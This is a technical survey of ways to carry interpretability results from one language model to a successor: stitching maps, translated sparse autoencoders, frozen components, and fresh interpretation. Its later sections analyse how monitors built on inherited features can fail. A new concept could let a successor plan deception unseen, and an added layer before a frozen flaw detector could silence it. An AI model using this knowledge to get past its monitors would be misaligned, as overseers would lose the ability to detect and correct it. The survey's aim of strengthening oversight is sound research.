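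Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, blame the training objective. A stitch trained only for correct answers may produce activations unlike any the receiving layers normally get. They recommend direct matching, which ignores the labels and fits the map so that the converted activations are as close as possible to the receiver's own on the same input. As a basic check, they tested whether each method rated a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network. Stitches trained on the task passed for 64% of layers in a convolutional network and 24% in a vision transformer, while direct matching always passed. Between separately trained copies, the matching error identified the corresponding layer 93% of the time for convolutional networks, but only 25% for vision transformers. These results are less reassuring for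 language models, which are also transformers.

Direct matching can also overstate how similar two models are. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one classifier on ordinary images and another on images with a coloured pixel that revealed the class. In deep layers, the two received high similarity scores under every standard way of fitting a stitch, including direct matching.

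Athanasiadis and colleagues address this by fitting the stitch on different inputs. For each image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activations in the sending network as x does. They then fit the stitch to the receiver's response to this new input, x′, and test it on real images. If the receiver relies on the same cues as the sender, it responds to x′ much as it does to x, and the stitch works. If it relies on other cues, x′ is mostly noise to it, so the stitch is fit to the wrong targets. With this method, similarity to the pixel-reading classifier dropped to chance. The researchers tested only image classifiers, and an equivalent check on language models would be valuable.

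### How a sparse autoencoder moves to another model

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied direct matching to language models. They used three pairs, each with a smaller model A and a larger model B from the same family, and fitted two affine maps between the residual streams:

up(a) = Ua + u

down(b) = Mb + m

Here a and b are the two models' streams at the same token. Training minimises four equally weighted squared errors. Two are for translation in each direction, comparing up(a) with b and down(b) with a. The other two are for round trips, comparing down(up(a)) with a and up(down(b)) with b. The team chose a layer in A and paired it with the layer in B whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

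To test the maps, they ran ordinary web text through the lower layers of one model, converted the stream, and finished the computation in the other model. The table gives the next-token prediction loss. The last column shows the loss when the stream is converted from B into A's smaller space and back again, without using any of A's layers.

| Models (A and B) | A alone | B alone | A, then B | B, then A | B, round trip |
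|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

The stitched models still predict text reasonably well, so the maps must preserve much of the information. But no combination of the two models does better than A alone. In the image experiments, by contrast, stronger lower layers improved a weaker network. The methods may account for some of the difference, because Bansal and colleagues trained their stitches on the task itself.

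In the last column, GPT-2 medium's loss rises by only 1.4% when its stream makes the round trip, so the smaller space can hold nearly everything the upper layers use. When GPT-2 small provides the lower layers, the loss is 11% higher than medium's. The most likely reason is that GPT-2 small doesn't compute some of what medium's upper layers use.

With the two maps, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for A becomes one for B. The SAE for A computes feature activations z and a reconstruction â:

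z = σ(Ea + e)

â = Dz + d

The function σ keeps the strong activations and sets the rest to zero. To use this SAE on B, convert B's stream down, apply the SAE, and convert the reconstruction back up:

z = σ(E(Mb + m) + e) = σ(EMb + (Em + e))

b̂ = U(Dz + d) + u = UDz + (Ud + u)

These equations have the same form as the original pair, because the maps are affine and σ is applied between them. The result is an ordinary SAE on B with encoder EM and dictionary UD. Feature i in A becomes feature i in B and can keep its written description.

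Suppose, for example, that A's stream has two entries and B's has three, with down(b) = (b₁, b₂ + b₃) and up(a) = (a₁, a₂/2, a₂/2). Applying up and then down returns any a exactly. Suppose also that a feature in A reads and writes the second entry. If B's stream is (4, 1, 5), down converts it to (4, 6), so the feature's activation is 6. The feature then writes (0, 6), which up converts to (0, 3, 3) before it is added to B's stream. In B, the feature therefore reads the sum of the second and third entries and writes equally to both.

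The translated SAEs were too inaccurate to use without changes. The Gemma SAE left 21% of the variance in the 2B model's stream unexplained, and 42% in the 9B model's. For GPT-2 the unexplained share rose from 11% to 39%, and for Pythia from 17% to 52%. Replacing the larger model's stream with the reconstruction raised that model's loss by 0.85 to 2.16.

The translated SAEs were a good starting point for training, however. For Pythia, an SAE that started from the translated version reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights, and the team repeated the experiment on GPT-2. The paper's headline saving of 50% comes from this comparison. That figure includes the computation needed to fit the maps but not to train the smaller model's SAE, and with small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved. The translated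 features also changed direction less during training than features that started from random weights. This gives researchers some reason to try the old descriptions first, but the descriptions still need checking because the features did change.

### Which features transfer well

For many purposes, a researcher needs to translate only a few directions. Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M and tested them on eight classification tasks. A probe trained on the smaller model's full residual stream was about as accurate on the larger model's converted stream as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Without retraining, probes that used only a few SAE features also beat probes that used randomly chosen features on most tasks, though they did poorly on tasks about programming code and on identifying languages. Retraining the probes on the same translated features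 recovered almost all the lost accuracy, so the features still contained the necessary information, but its relation to the answer had changed.

The researchers tested steering vectors on the Gemma pair. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in this case to make it reply in another language to prompts that don't ask for one. The table gives the share of the 9B model's replies that were in the target language. Without steering, that share was at most 1%.

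| Language | Vector computed in the 9B model | Vector translated from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Translation tended to work better for languages that are common in web text. Oddly, the 9B model's own (native) vector mostly failed for French, as it did for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. Including these four languages narrows the gap between native and translated vectors. Across all 20 languages, the native vectors succeeded 32% of the time and the translated ones 22%, but without those four the rates are 37% and 13%. Vectors for instructions about format generally transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because such vectors depend on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which the text used to fit the maps did not contain.

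The team also compared two kinds of feature. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the content but keep the structure, so "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and the rest as semantic. For each feature, they multiplied its activation by its direct effect on the score of the next token, and measured how closely this product agreed between the two models.

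Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features were more polarised, with some transferring very well and others hardly at all. Chen and colleagues think that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while handling grammar and structure much as smaller models do. This makes safety work harder, because the features that people most want to monitor, such as signs of deception or a dangerous topic, are likely to be semantic. Average transfer quality is a poor guide to whether any one of these features has transferred.

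A few features kept their known functions after translation. Two features in GPT-2 small that seem to regulate the model's confidence kept their characteristic pattern of writing strongly into directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. Another feature switches off an attention head by making it attend to the token at the start of the text. Ablating the feature's input to a head in GPT-2 medium reduced attention to that token, so it could still switch off a head there. But the feature also did the opposite in GPT-2 medium, switching attention on, and the team could not explain why. Its old description is therefore still correct but incomplete in the new model.

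### Bridges from a dense model to a readable one

A map fitted after training is limited by how well the two models already match. Gao and colleagues instead started with an ordinary dense model and trained a weight-sparse model to match it, so that anything they understood in the sparse model would have a counterpart in the dense one.

Bridges connect the two models before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which applies a linear map to the dense model's stream and keeps only the largest entries, and a decoder, which maps the sparse model's stream back linearly. A bridge is therefore a kind of sparse autoencoder, except that its features are the channels of a working model. Let d_i and s_i be the dense and sparse streams at position i, with encoder f_i and decoder g_i. Training adds three terms to the sparse model's usual loss on predicting text:

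- a matching term, which penalises the squared differences between f_i(d_i) and s_i and between g_i(s_i) and d_i, relative to the size of the target
- a dense-to-sparse term, which runs the dense model up to position i, converts its stream with f_i and finishes in the sparse model
- a sparse-to-dense term, which runs the sparse model up to position i, converts its stream with g_i and finishes in the dense model.

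The last two terms use hybrid forward passes, in which one model begins a prediction and the other completes it. They penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the hybrid's predictions and the dense model's. With L layers, there are 2^L ways to mix the two models, or 256 for a four-layer transformer, which has eight attention and feed-forward layers in total. Training on all of them would take too much compute, so Gao and colleagues used only the hybrids that switch models once.

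They then tried to change the dense model's behaviour through the sparse one. In a four-layer sparse model, they found a channel that recorded whether a Python string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They took a prompt with a double mark and calculated the change that would make the channel's activation match that for a single mark. The bridge converted this change into a direction in the dense model's stream, and adding it sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect, though still the intended one.

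Gao and colleagues call this a preliminary exploration. They steered one small dense model on two tasks, through channels they picked by hand, and describe the results as consistent with editing the intended property. The tests show that the converted directions influence the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit. Hybrids trained to give the right output could also have the weakness Balogh and Jelasity found, where a map produces unusual activations that happen to work. The matching term and the large number of switching points should make this less likely.

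Because weight-sparse models take so much compute to train, Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

### Translation across model families

Chen and colleagues stayed within families, where both models split text into the same tokens. Across families, the tokens differ, so positions don't correspond exactly. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, avoided this problem by recording only each unit's strongest activation in a passage. They took an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with a written label for each feature, and fitted maps to models from the GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama families, some of them several times larger. The best of the five methods they compared allowed only rotations and reflections. Using a Gemma feature for chess, they found units in Llama that were active on descriptions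 of chess games and chess software. Taking the maximum over a passage discards word order and position, so the method seems better suited to finding topics than structural features.

Ognev and colleagues preserved positions by cutting text into short windows that decode to the same characters in every model. They trained a single dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature number i is meant to be the same feature in all four. In half of the training steps, the models jointly determine which features are active. In the other half, one random model determines this for all four, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. Each model's feature activations must also reconstruct the other models' streams.

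This shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. For all 12 ordered pairs of models, activations from one model's encoder reconstructed the other model's stream better than the strongest affine stitch did. Training rewards agreement between the models, so some agreement is guaranteed. It is stronger evidence that largely the same features were active, with correlated strengths, when features were selected separately for each model. Shared descriptions also scored about as well as descriptions written for separate SAEs, but only among features whose descriptions had passed a strict test of clarity. The four models are similar in size, so these results concern differences between model families more than the step from a weaker model to a stronger one.

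*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also learns a dictionary across model families, and uses it to transfer a steering vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from Llama to Qwen. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) converts features of models with 1 and 4 billion parameters into the space of a 27-billion-parameter model trained to describe features in words. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) maps several layers of one model to several of the other, so it doesn't assume that layers come in matching pairs.

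### Features that the smaller model lacks

A map fitted from a smaller model can carry only the features that the smaller model has. Part of this limit comes from the smaller model having fewer dimensions. In the three-entry example, down(b) keeps b₂ and b₃ only as their sum. The streams (4, 1, 5) and (4, 5, 1) both convert to (4, 6), so every feature translated from A has the same value on both. In general, if the streams have d_A and d_B dimensions, with d_B larger, the matrix M sends at least d_B − d_A independent directions to zero. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium has 1,024, so at least 256 independent directions in GPT-2 medium have no effect on any translated feature.

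The limit would remain even if the two streams had the same width. Every column of the translated dictionary UD comes from a column of D, so the dictionary has no entry for a concept that only the successor learned. Further training can add one, but then someone has to interpret it from scratch. A shared dictionary has a similar problem when a new model joins it. Ognev and colleagues keep the dictionary fixed and train only the new model's encoder, decoder and biases to match the features that the original models select.

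The reconstruction error gives some warning, since it rises when a new concept takes up much of the stream. But errors in the map also raise it, as the 42% for Gemma shows, and a new concept can affect behaviour without taking up much of the stream. If the successor used such a concept to plan a deception, a monitor built only from translated features could show nothing unusual.

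## Freezing understood parts and building around them

A developer freezes an understood part by excluding its weights from training, so the successor can learn only in its new parts. If the developer freezes the bracket counter's two attention heads, for example, further training cannot change their matrices. Freezing avoids the problem with copying, where a part keeps its function only until training changes it. It also avoids the problem with translation, where a feature is only as accurate as the map used to translate it.

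The case for freezing understood parts is strong. An explanation of a component is largely a claim about what it outputs for each input, and if the component is frozen, that claim stays true on every input, including untested ones. Function-preserving growth guarantees that the whole model behaves the same, but only until the first weight update, whereas freezing keeps one part the same for as long as it stays frozen. Anyone can check that the part is unchanged by comparing two files. When the successor behaves differently from its source, freezing narrows the search for the cause, which must involve something new. Freezing also saves developers the memory that Adam's running averages would take up.

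### Speech networks joined by glue

Waibel (1989) gave an early example of this approach in *Modular Construction of Time-Delay Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*, building a larger speech recogniser from two small ones. One distinguished the consonants b, d and g, and the other p, t and k, each with over 98% accuracy. These parts were understood to some degree, since earlier analysis of the b, d, g networks had found hidden units that detected boundaries between sounds and the movement of formants, the resonant frequencies of the voice.

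Waibel tried several ways of building a network for all six consonants.

| Method | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Take the strongest output from either small network | 60.5% |
| Train one large network from scratch | 98.3% |
| Freeze both first hidden layers and train new layers above them | 98.1% |
| The same, with four more units from a network that detects voicing | 98.4% |
| The same, with four untrained "glue" units in place of the voicing units | 98.4% |
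| Unfreeze the whole glue network and train it a little longer | 98.6% |

The first method failed because neither network was trained on the other's consonants, so its outputs for them were meaningless. The frozen hidden layers were still useful once new layers were trained to use their outputs, which took a few hours, compared with 18 days to train the large network.

Waibel suspected that the frozen layers lacked a feature for voicing, which separates b from p. The glue units could learn whatever was missing because their connections to the input were trainable. They did no better than the four units from the voicing network, so in this case units with a known purpose worked as well as unexplained ones. The differences among the last four rows are small, but the best result came from unfreezing the layers.

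### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, froze entire networks. They trained one network, which they call a column, to play a video game, and then froze it. For the next game they added a second column with random weights, and let each of its layers also read from the old column. Leaving out biases, layer i of the new column computes

new(i) = f( W new(i−1) + U old(i−1) )

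where f is the rectifier, W holds the new column's own weights and U holds the lateral connections from the old one. A third column would have a U for each of its two predecessors. Training changes only the newest W and U. The lateral connections run in one direction, so the new column can't affect the old one, which computes exactly what it did before when it sees the same screen. The new column may "reuse, modify or ignore" what it reads.

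The table shows median scores on new games, relative to a network trained only on the new game. The score is the area under the learning curve, so faster learning raises it.

| Method | Variants of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only on the new game | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Retrain only the old network's output layer | 7 | 21 | 85 |
| Retrain the whole old network | 160 | 110 | 112 |
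| New column beside a frozen random column | 131 | 95 | 108 |
| New column beside a frozen trained column | 169 | 112 | 115 |

By this measure, freezing the old network and adding a column was about as good as retraining everything. Progressive networks have a larger advantage in mean score (491 against 235 in the mazes), but much of it comes from a few large successes. The second row shows the risk of freezing nearly everything and adding too little. In the Pong variants, a frozen network with a new output layer mostly failed to learn at all.

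Rusu and colleagues also measured how strongly the new column's choices depended on each old layer. When the new game was a mirror image of Pong, the network reused the old vision layers and relearned most of the layer that decides how to move. Among the Atari games, transfer was worst when the new column relied completely on the old vision layers and best when it added new features to the old ones. The team suggests that old features may lead training quickly to a mediocre solution. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a successor will consist mostly of understood parts, because the successors that did best also built new parts that nobody had explained.

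Progressive networks also need many weights, because the number grows with the square of the number of columns, and someone has to choose the right column for each task. A recent version for robots, *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026), reduces the number of weights by replacing each square lateral matrix with the product of two thin ones. For layers of width 1,000 and a rank of 10, that means 20,000 weights instead of a million. It also multiplies each old column's contribution by a gate between 0 and 1, which training raises if the old column helps and lowers if it doesn't. A researcher can infer from a gate near 0 that the new column is ignoring an old one, but a gate near 1 doesn't show what the new column uses the old one for.

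### Growing a language model on frozen layers

*Growing Transformers* (Bochkov, 2025) applied a similar idea to language models, mainly to save memory. The method trains a shallow transformer, freezes its layers, adds randomly initialized layers on top, and trains only the new layers and the output layer. In the main comparison, the model grew to nine layers, three at a time.

The token embeddings were fixed too. One version derived them from the visual form of Unicode characters. Another used only the token's ID, written as 16 binary digits and repeated to fill the vector. The table gives the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on the training text, so lower is better.

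| Embeddings | All layers trained together | Grown on frozen layers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 3.77 | 4.04 |
| Fixed, from character shapes | 3.71 | 4.12 |
| Fixed, 16 binary digits | 3.72 | 4.16 |

Fixing the embeddings did no visible harm when all the layers trained together. Growing a model on frozen layers raised perplexity by 7 to 12%, but required training only 105 million weights at any one time, compared with 180.5 million when the layers trained together above fixed character embeddings. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because each layer of a grown model also trained for only part of the run.

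Bochkov ran each version once, using the same settings throughout, and didn't tune the ordinary models separately. More importantly, Bochkov didn't compare this method with growth that copies layers or preserves the old function. The new layers start with random weights, so adding them immediately changes the model's outputs. When the last three layers were added to the version with character embeddings, its recorded loss jumped from 1.44 to 2.02 before recovering, even though every older layer was intact.

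For a longer run that ended with 16 layers, Bochkov found strict freezing too rigid and alternated it with stages of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices, so the layer computes (W + BA)x. In the last LoRA stage, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, rose from 24.6% to 28.9%. That stage also contained far more instruction data, so the adapters may not have caused the gain.

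For interpretability, a layer with such a correction is effectively no longer frozen. W is unchanged on disk, but the model uses W + BA, and Bochkov merged the two at the end. The corrections had ranks of up to 797 in a model of width 1,024, which is enough to alter a layer in almost any way.

### Plugging a small model into a larger one

In the work described so far, the new parts start from nothing. A developer with an understood small model and a strong large one might prefer to keep both. Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, a paper from Google, joined two frozen language models with trained attention layers. At regular intervals, a learned linear map P converts the small model's stream A to the width of the large model's stream B, and the large model attends to the result:

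B → B + attention(queries from B; keys and values from PA)

Only P and the new attention layers train. In one test, the small model had memorised 25,000 pairs, each a short string and a number, and the large one could do arithmetic but had never seen the pairs. The task was to evaluate sums written with the strings. Alone, the small model got 0.7% right and the large one 0.0%. Together they got 84.3%, after training on examples that covered only a fifth of the strings.

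The Google team added a small model trained on rare languages to a large model, and the pair translated into English better than the large model alone for 175 of 192 languages. When the team used an untrained small model instead, the pair did better for only 43, so the new layers had not simply learned the tasks themselves.

This arrangement protects the small model better than the large one. The small model receives only text, so its activations on a given passage don't change. But the large model's later layers now receive a stream that the new attention has altered. Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic with numbers fell slightly, from 73.7% for the large model alone to 72.0% for the pair, so a frozen model can evidently lose some of an old skill.

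### Layers that adapted to each other

A frozen part may also be hard for new layers to use, even when it contains everything they need. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues showed this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer image classifier on each. They then copied the first n layers of the B network, froze them, gave the remaining layers new random weights, and trained the resulting network on B again.

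With one or two frozen layers, the new network matched the old one. With three to six it did worse, even though the task was the same and the discarded upper layers had worked well with the frozen ones. The drop in performance was largest at four and five layers. Yosinski and colleagues attribute it to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training in a way that retraining only the upper layers could not recover. The drop disappeared when the team let the copied layers train as well.

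Freezing layers from the A network and training the rest on B caused a second problem, because deeper features are more specific to the classes they were trained on. With seven frozen layers, performance dropped by about 8%. It dropped by 25% when the two halves of the data were as different as possible, with man-made objects in one and natural objects in the other. When the layers from A were not frozen, the networks that started from them beat those trained only on B by 1.6% on average.

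*Multifaceted Analysis of Fine-Tuning in Deep Model for Visual Recognition* (2019) similarly found that, on small datasets, training all the layers worked better than freezing some, and that co-adaptation did less damage when the old and new tasks were close. Waibel's good results fit this pattern, since he froze only first layers, where Yosinski and colleagues also found no loss. Freezing looks less promising for the bracket counter, because if only its two heads were frozen, the new model would have to relearn the apparent amplifier between them.

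A component may fit more easily into a new model that descends from its original one. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied weight matrices between Phi-3 and its update, Phi-3.5, with no training afterwards. In one setting, adding 64 matrices from Phi-3 raised Phi-3.5's accuracy on maths problems from 16% to 26%, while Phi-3 itself scored 30%. But there were only 50 problems, so the score rose from 8 correct answers to 13, and this was the best result from five transplant sizes tested on those same problems. The result is encouraging evidence that closely related models are compatible, but it is weak evidence of how much skill was transferred.

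### Rebuilding from the explanation

A more radical idea is to keep only an explanation of how a model works and discard its weights. Researchers would interpret a strong but untrusted model and write down what each part does. For each part, they would train a small new model to imitate a person carrying out that description. In a system for finding cars in images, one small model would learn from human labels to mark edges. Others would use its output to locate wheels and windows, and another would use their outputs to mark where a car probably is.

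The assembled network would match its explanation by construction, as long as each small model did on new images what it had learned to do on the labelled ones. Researchers could also leave out some parts, such as any that reason about human supervisors. Running so many models would be very expensive, so a developer would probably train a single network to imitate the assembly, and could then use the assembly only for spot checks.

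The difficulty is choosing how large a part should be. The smallest parts might only check whether two signals are both present. Such parts are easy to describe exactly, and a network rebuilt from them would perform well, but a list of a million of them wouldn't show whether the model was seeking power. A large part with a job like "predict how the customer will react" is much more informative, but nobody could describe it precisely enough to rebuild it, and a person might not be able to do the job at all. One compromise is to rebuild the parts that people understand and leave the others as they are, but this gives up the guarantee for the parts that most need it.

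Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried something close to this on one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M. They first replaced the layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature. Another then predicted each feature's activation from the explanation and the text alone, and they replaced the real activations with these predictions.

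The result was about as bad as deleting the layer's output, even after the team rescaled the predictions to have the right overall distribution. Most of the error came from explanations that wrongly switched on inactive features. If this happened to just 1% of inactive features, about 330 would be active by mistake, ten times the number that should be active. The actual rate was about 20%. These explanations were sentences written by a 2025 pipeline for a small model, and better ones should give better results. But an explanation can sound right, and even score well on selected examples, while being far too imprecise to rebuild the part from.

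### What the freeze doesn't cover

Suppose that g is a frozen part. The rest of the model determines what reaches g and what happens to its output, so the model's behaviour has the form

behaviour = R( g( U(text) ), everything else )

where U stands for the computation before g and R for the computation after it. Freezing g fixes neither U nor R.

Suppose a code-review model has a detector for security flaws. The detector's output is d = max(0, f − 1), where f is the strength of a "flaw" direction in the residual stream. On a flawed program, f is 4, so d is 3. On a safe program, f and d are both 0. The source model computes a score of 2d − 2 and warns the user if the score is positive.

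A developer freezes all of this and adds a new layer after the detector. The successor then trains on programs written for security courses. These programs are meant to contain a flaw, so an exercise is faulty if it lacks one. The new layer learns to add 4 − 4d to the score, which makes the total 2 − 2d.

| Program | Detector output d | Source's score, 2d − 2 | Successor's score, 2 − 2d |
|---|---|---|---|
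| Flawed | 3 | 4, warns | −4, approves |
| Safe | 0 | −2, approves | 2, warns |

If the successor applies this to ordinary code, it approves dangerous programs and warns about safe ones. The detector has the same weights and is active on the same programs as before, so it would pass any test run on it alone. The reversal appears only when someone intervenes on d and watches the final decision. Setting d to zero on a flawed program makes the source stop warning and the successor start. Real training would rarely produce such a clean reversal, but one new layer that applies a negative weight to an old signal is enough to cause it. In one experiment, Lok's grown model lost its old skill when all the original weights were frozen and the new blocks came after them.

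The detector is still useful for monitoring, because a person who reads d directly will learn whether the program has a flaw, even though the successor now acts on that information in the opposite way. Freezing a component can therefore preserve its use as a monitor better than it preserves the model's behaviour.

Even the monitor fails if new parts can change the detector's input. Suppose another new layer, placed before the detector, subtracts 3 from the flaw direction. On a flawed program f is now 1, so d is 0 and the detector is silent. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, provide a striking example of how much altered inputs can matter. They coupled two frozen copies of a small language model, only one of which could use a calculator, through an interface that updates the receiving model's stream as

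h → (1 − σ)h + σ f(h′)

Here h′ is the sender's stream, f is a learned translation, and σ is a gate that depends on the receiver's own state. With the calculator's help, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 37.7% to 95.7%. Accuracy on a standard set of school word problems fell from 50.0% to 36.2%, even though no weight in either model had changed. None of the 889 wirings the team tried matched the uncoupled model on those problems. Flamant and colleagues think the incoming signals disrupted reasoning the model already did well.

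Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, saw a related failure when they stitched two frozen language models together with a trained adapter. The combined models could answer multiple-choice questions, though none did as well as the stronger of the two originals. Their next-word predictions got much worse on Wikipedia articles, a kind of text the adapter had not trained on.

The frozen part's position therefore matters a lot. In Bochkov's models and in progressive networks, everything before a frozen layer is also frozen, so the layer always responds the same way to a given input. However, it can still receive new kinds of input. Rusu and colleagues found that a vision filter learned on ordinary Pong was of little use when they added visual noise to the game, and the new column had to learn another. New layers can also bypass a frozen part. If the code reviewer developed a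 better flaw detector of its own, the old one would still work perfectly but no longer affect the result.

A developer could close some of these gaps by freezing more of the model, or by preventing new layers from writing to the channels that the detector reads and the score uses, but each restriction limits what the successor can learn. In the extreme case, the developer freezes the whole source model, as in a progressive network's first column. People could still consult it and trust their explanation of its answer, but the successor's decisions would come from a new column that someone would have to interpret from the beginning.

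## Interpreting each new model afresh

If researchers have to interpret the successor's new parts from scratch anyway, it may be simpler not to carry over any components or their explanations. Developers would then train each model however they liked, and researchers would focus on tools that work quickly on any model and can be reused from one generation to the next.

### Abilities the source never had

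An explanation carried over from the source model covers, at best, everything the source could do, so it leaves the successor's new abilities unexplained. Those abilities are the main reason people check a successor. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow.

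Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is worrying because overseers can learn less by reading what it writes. If a source model could solve such problems only by writing down the steps, it has no component that explains how the successor solves them without doing so.

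A new model can also have new faults. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a tool that turns activations into text. The text suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language, often before the prompt gave any plausible cue. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language. An explanation of an older model could not have included this fault, because it came from the new model's training data.

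Old explanations may still be useful. A successor can build a new ability partly from old parts, and an inherited mechanism for refusing harmful requests matters as much as it did before. An old explanation helps more when the new ability relies more on the old parts, and it would help least if the successor predicted the world in a new way.

### Working around an old component

A successor can also keep an old component intact but stop relying on it, as when the code reviewer develops a better flaw detector. Experiments on self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers remove a component, make this more plausible.

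In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and later layers can change in response.

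For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these reactions were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score. If such a layer adds 2 points to the right answer's score, removing it lowers that score by only about 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit to the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the size of the reaction.

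This model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair, since it trains a network to cope with missing neurons. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would reward networks that can cope with the damage.

Some self-repair occurs because the model suppresses a word less strongly. GPT-2 small has three attention heads that copy a name from earlier in the text to the output, and other heads, called negative heads, that lower the score of a word that earlier layers already favour. When the copying heads are removed, earlier layers favour the name less, so the negative heads lower its score less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this case to two negative heads. Other heads act as backups through a different mechanism. *Explorations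 of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for every attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training text, using the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. The model partly made up for the removal of many heads in later layers, and the pattern held across model sizes and families.

Self-repair makes it harder to tell whether a successor still uses an inherited component. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model whose output is y = x + f, where x is the component's output and f is what the other parts add. The table applies their two cases to an input for which x = 2.

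| Case | Component | Other parts | Output | Other parts after removal | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Erasure | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing a component doesn't change the model's output under either self-repair or erasure. In self-repair, the component performs its function while present, and a backup takes over when it is removed. In erasure, the component still writes its signal, but a later part cancels it. Ablation alone can't distinguish these cases, so testing an inherited component also requires measuring what the other parts write while it is present.

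These experiments all show that when something is suddenly removed from a finished model, other parts can often take over. This may also weaken the pressure on training to keep any one part working, since damage to a component hurts performance much less if other layers compensate for 70% of the damage. The experiments don't show a successor gradually abandoning a working component during further training, but researchers could catch such a bypass as it develops by retesting the inherited component at intervals.

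### What automated tools can do

The work involved used to be a strong argument against interpreting each new model from scratch. Explaining circuits by hand is slow, and a sparse autoencoder for a large model can have millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source pipeline in which language models write and evaluate the feature descriptions. As such tools improve, the effort saved by translating an old autoencoder matters less.

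Neurons may also be easier to interpret than most researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls a 2023 OpenAI project that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, roughly 90% had one main job and another 7% or so had two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broad "one job" can be, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures.

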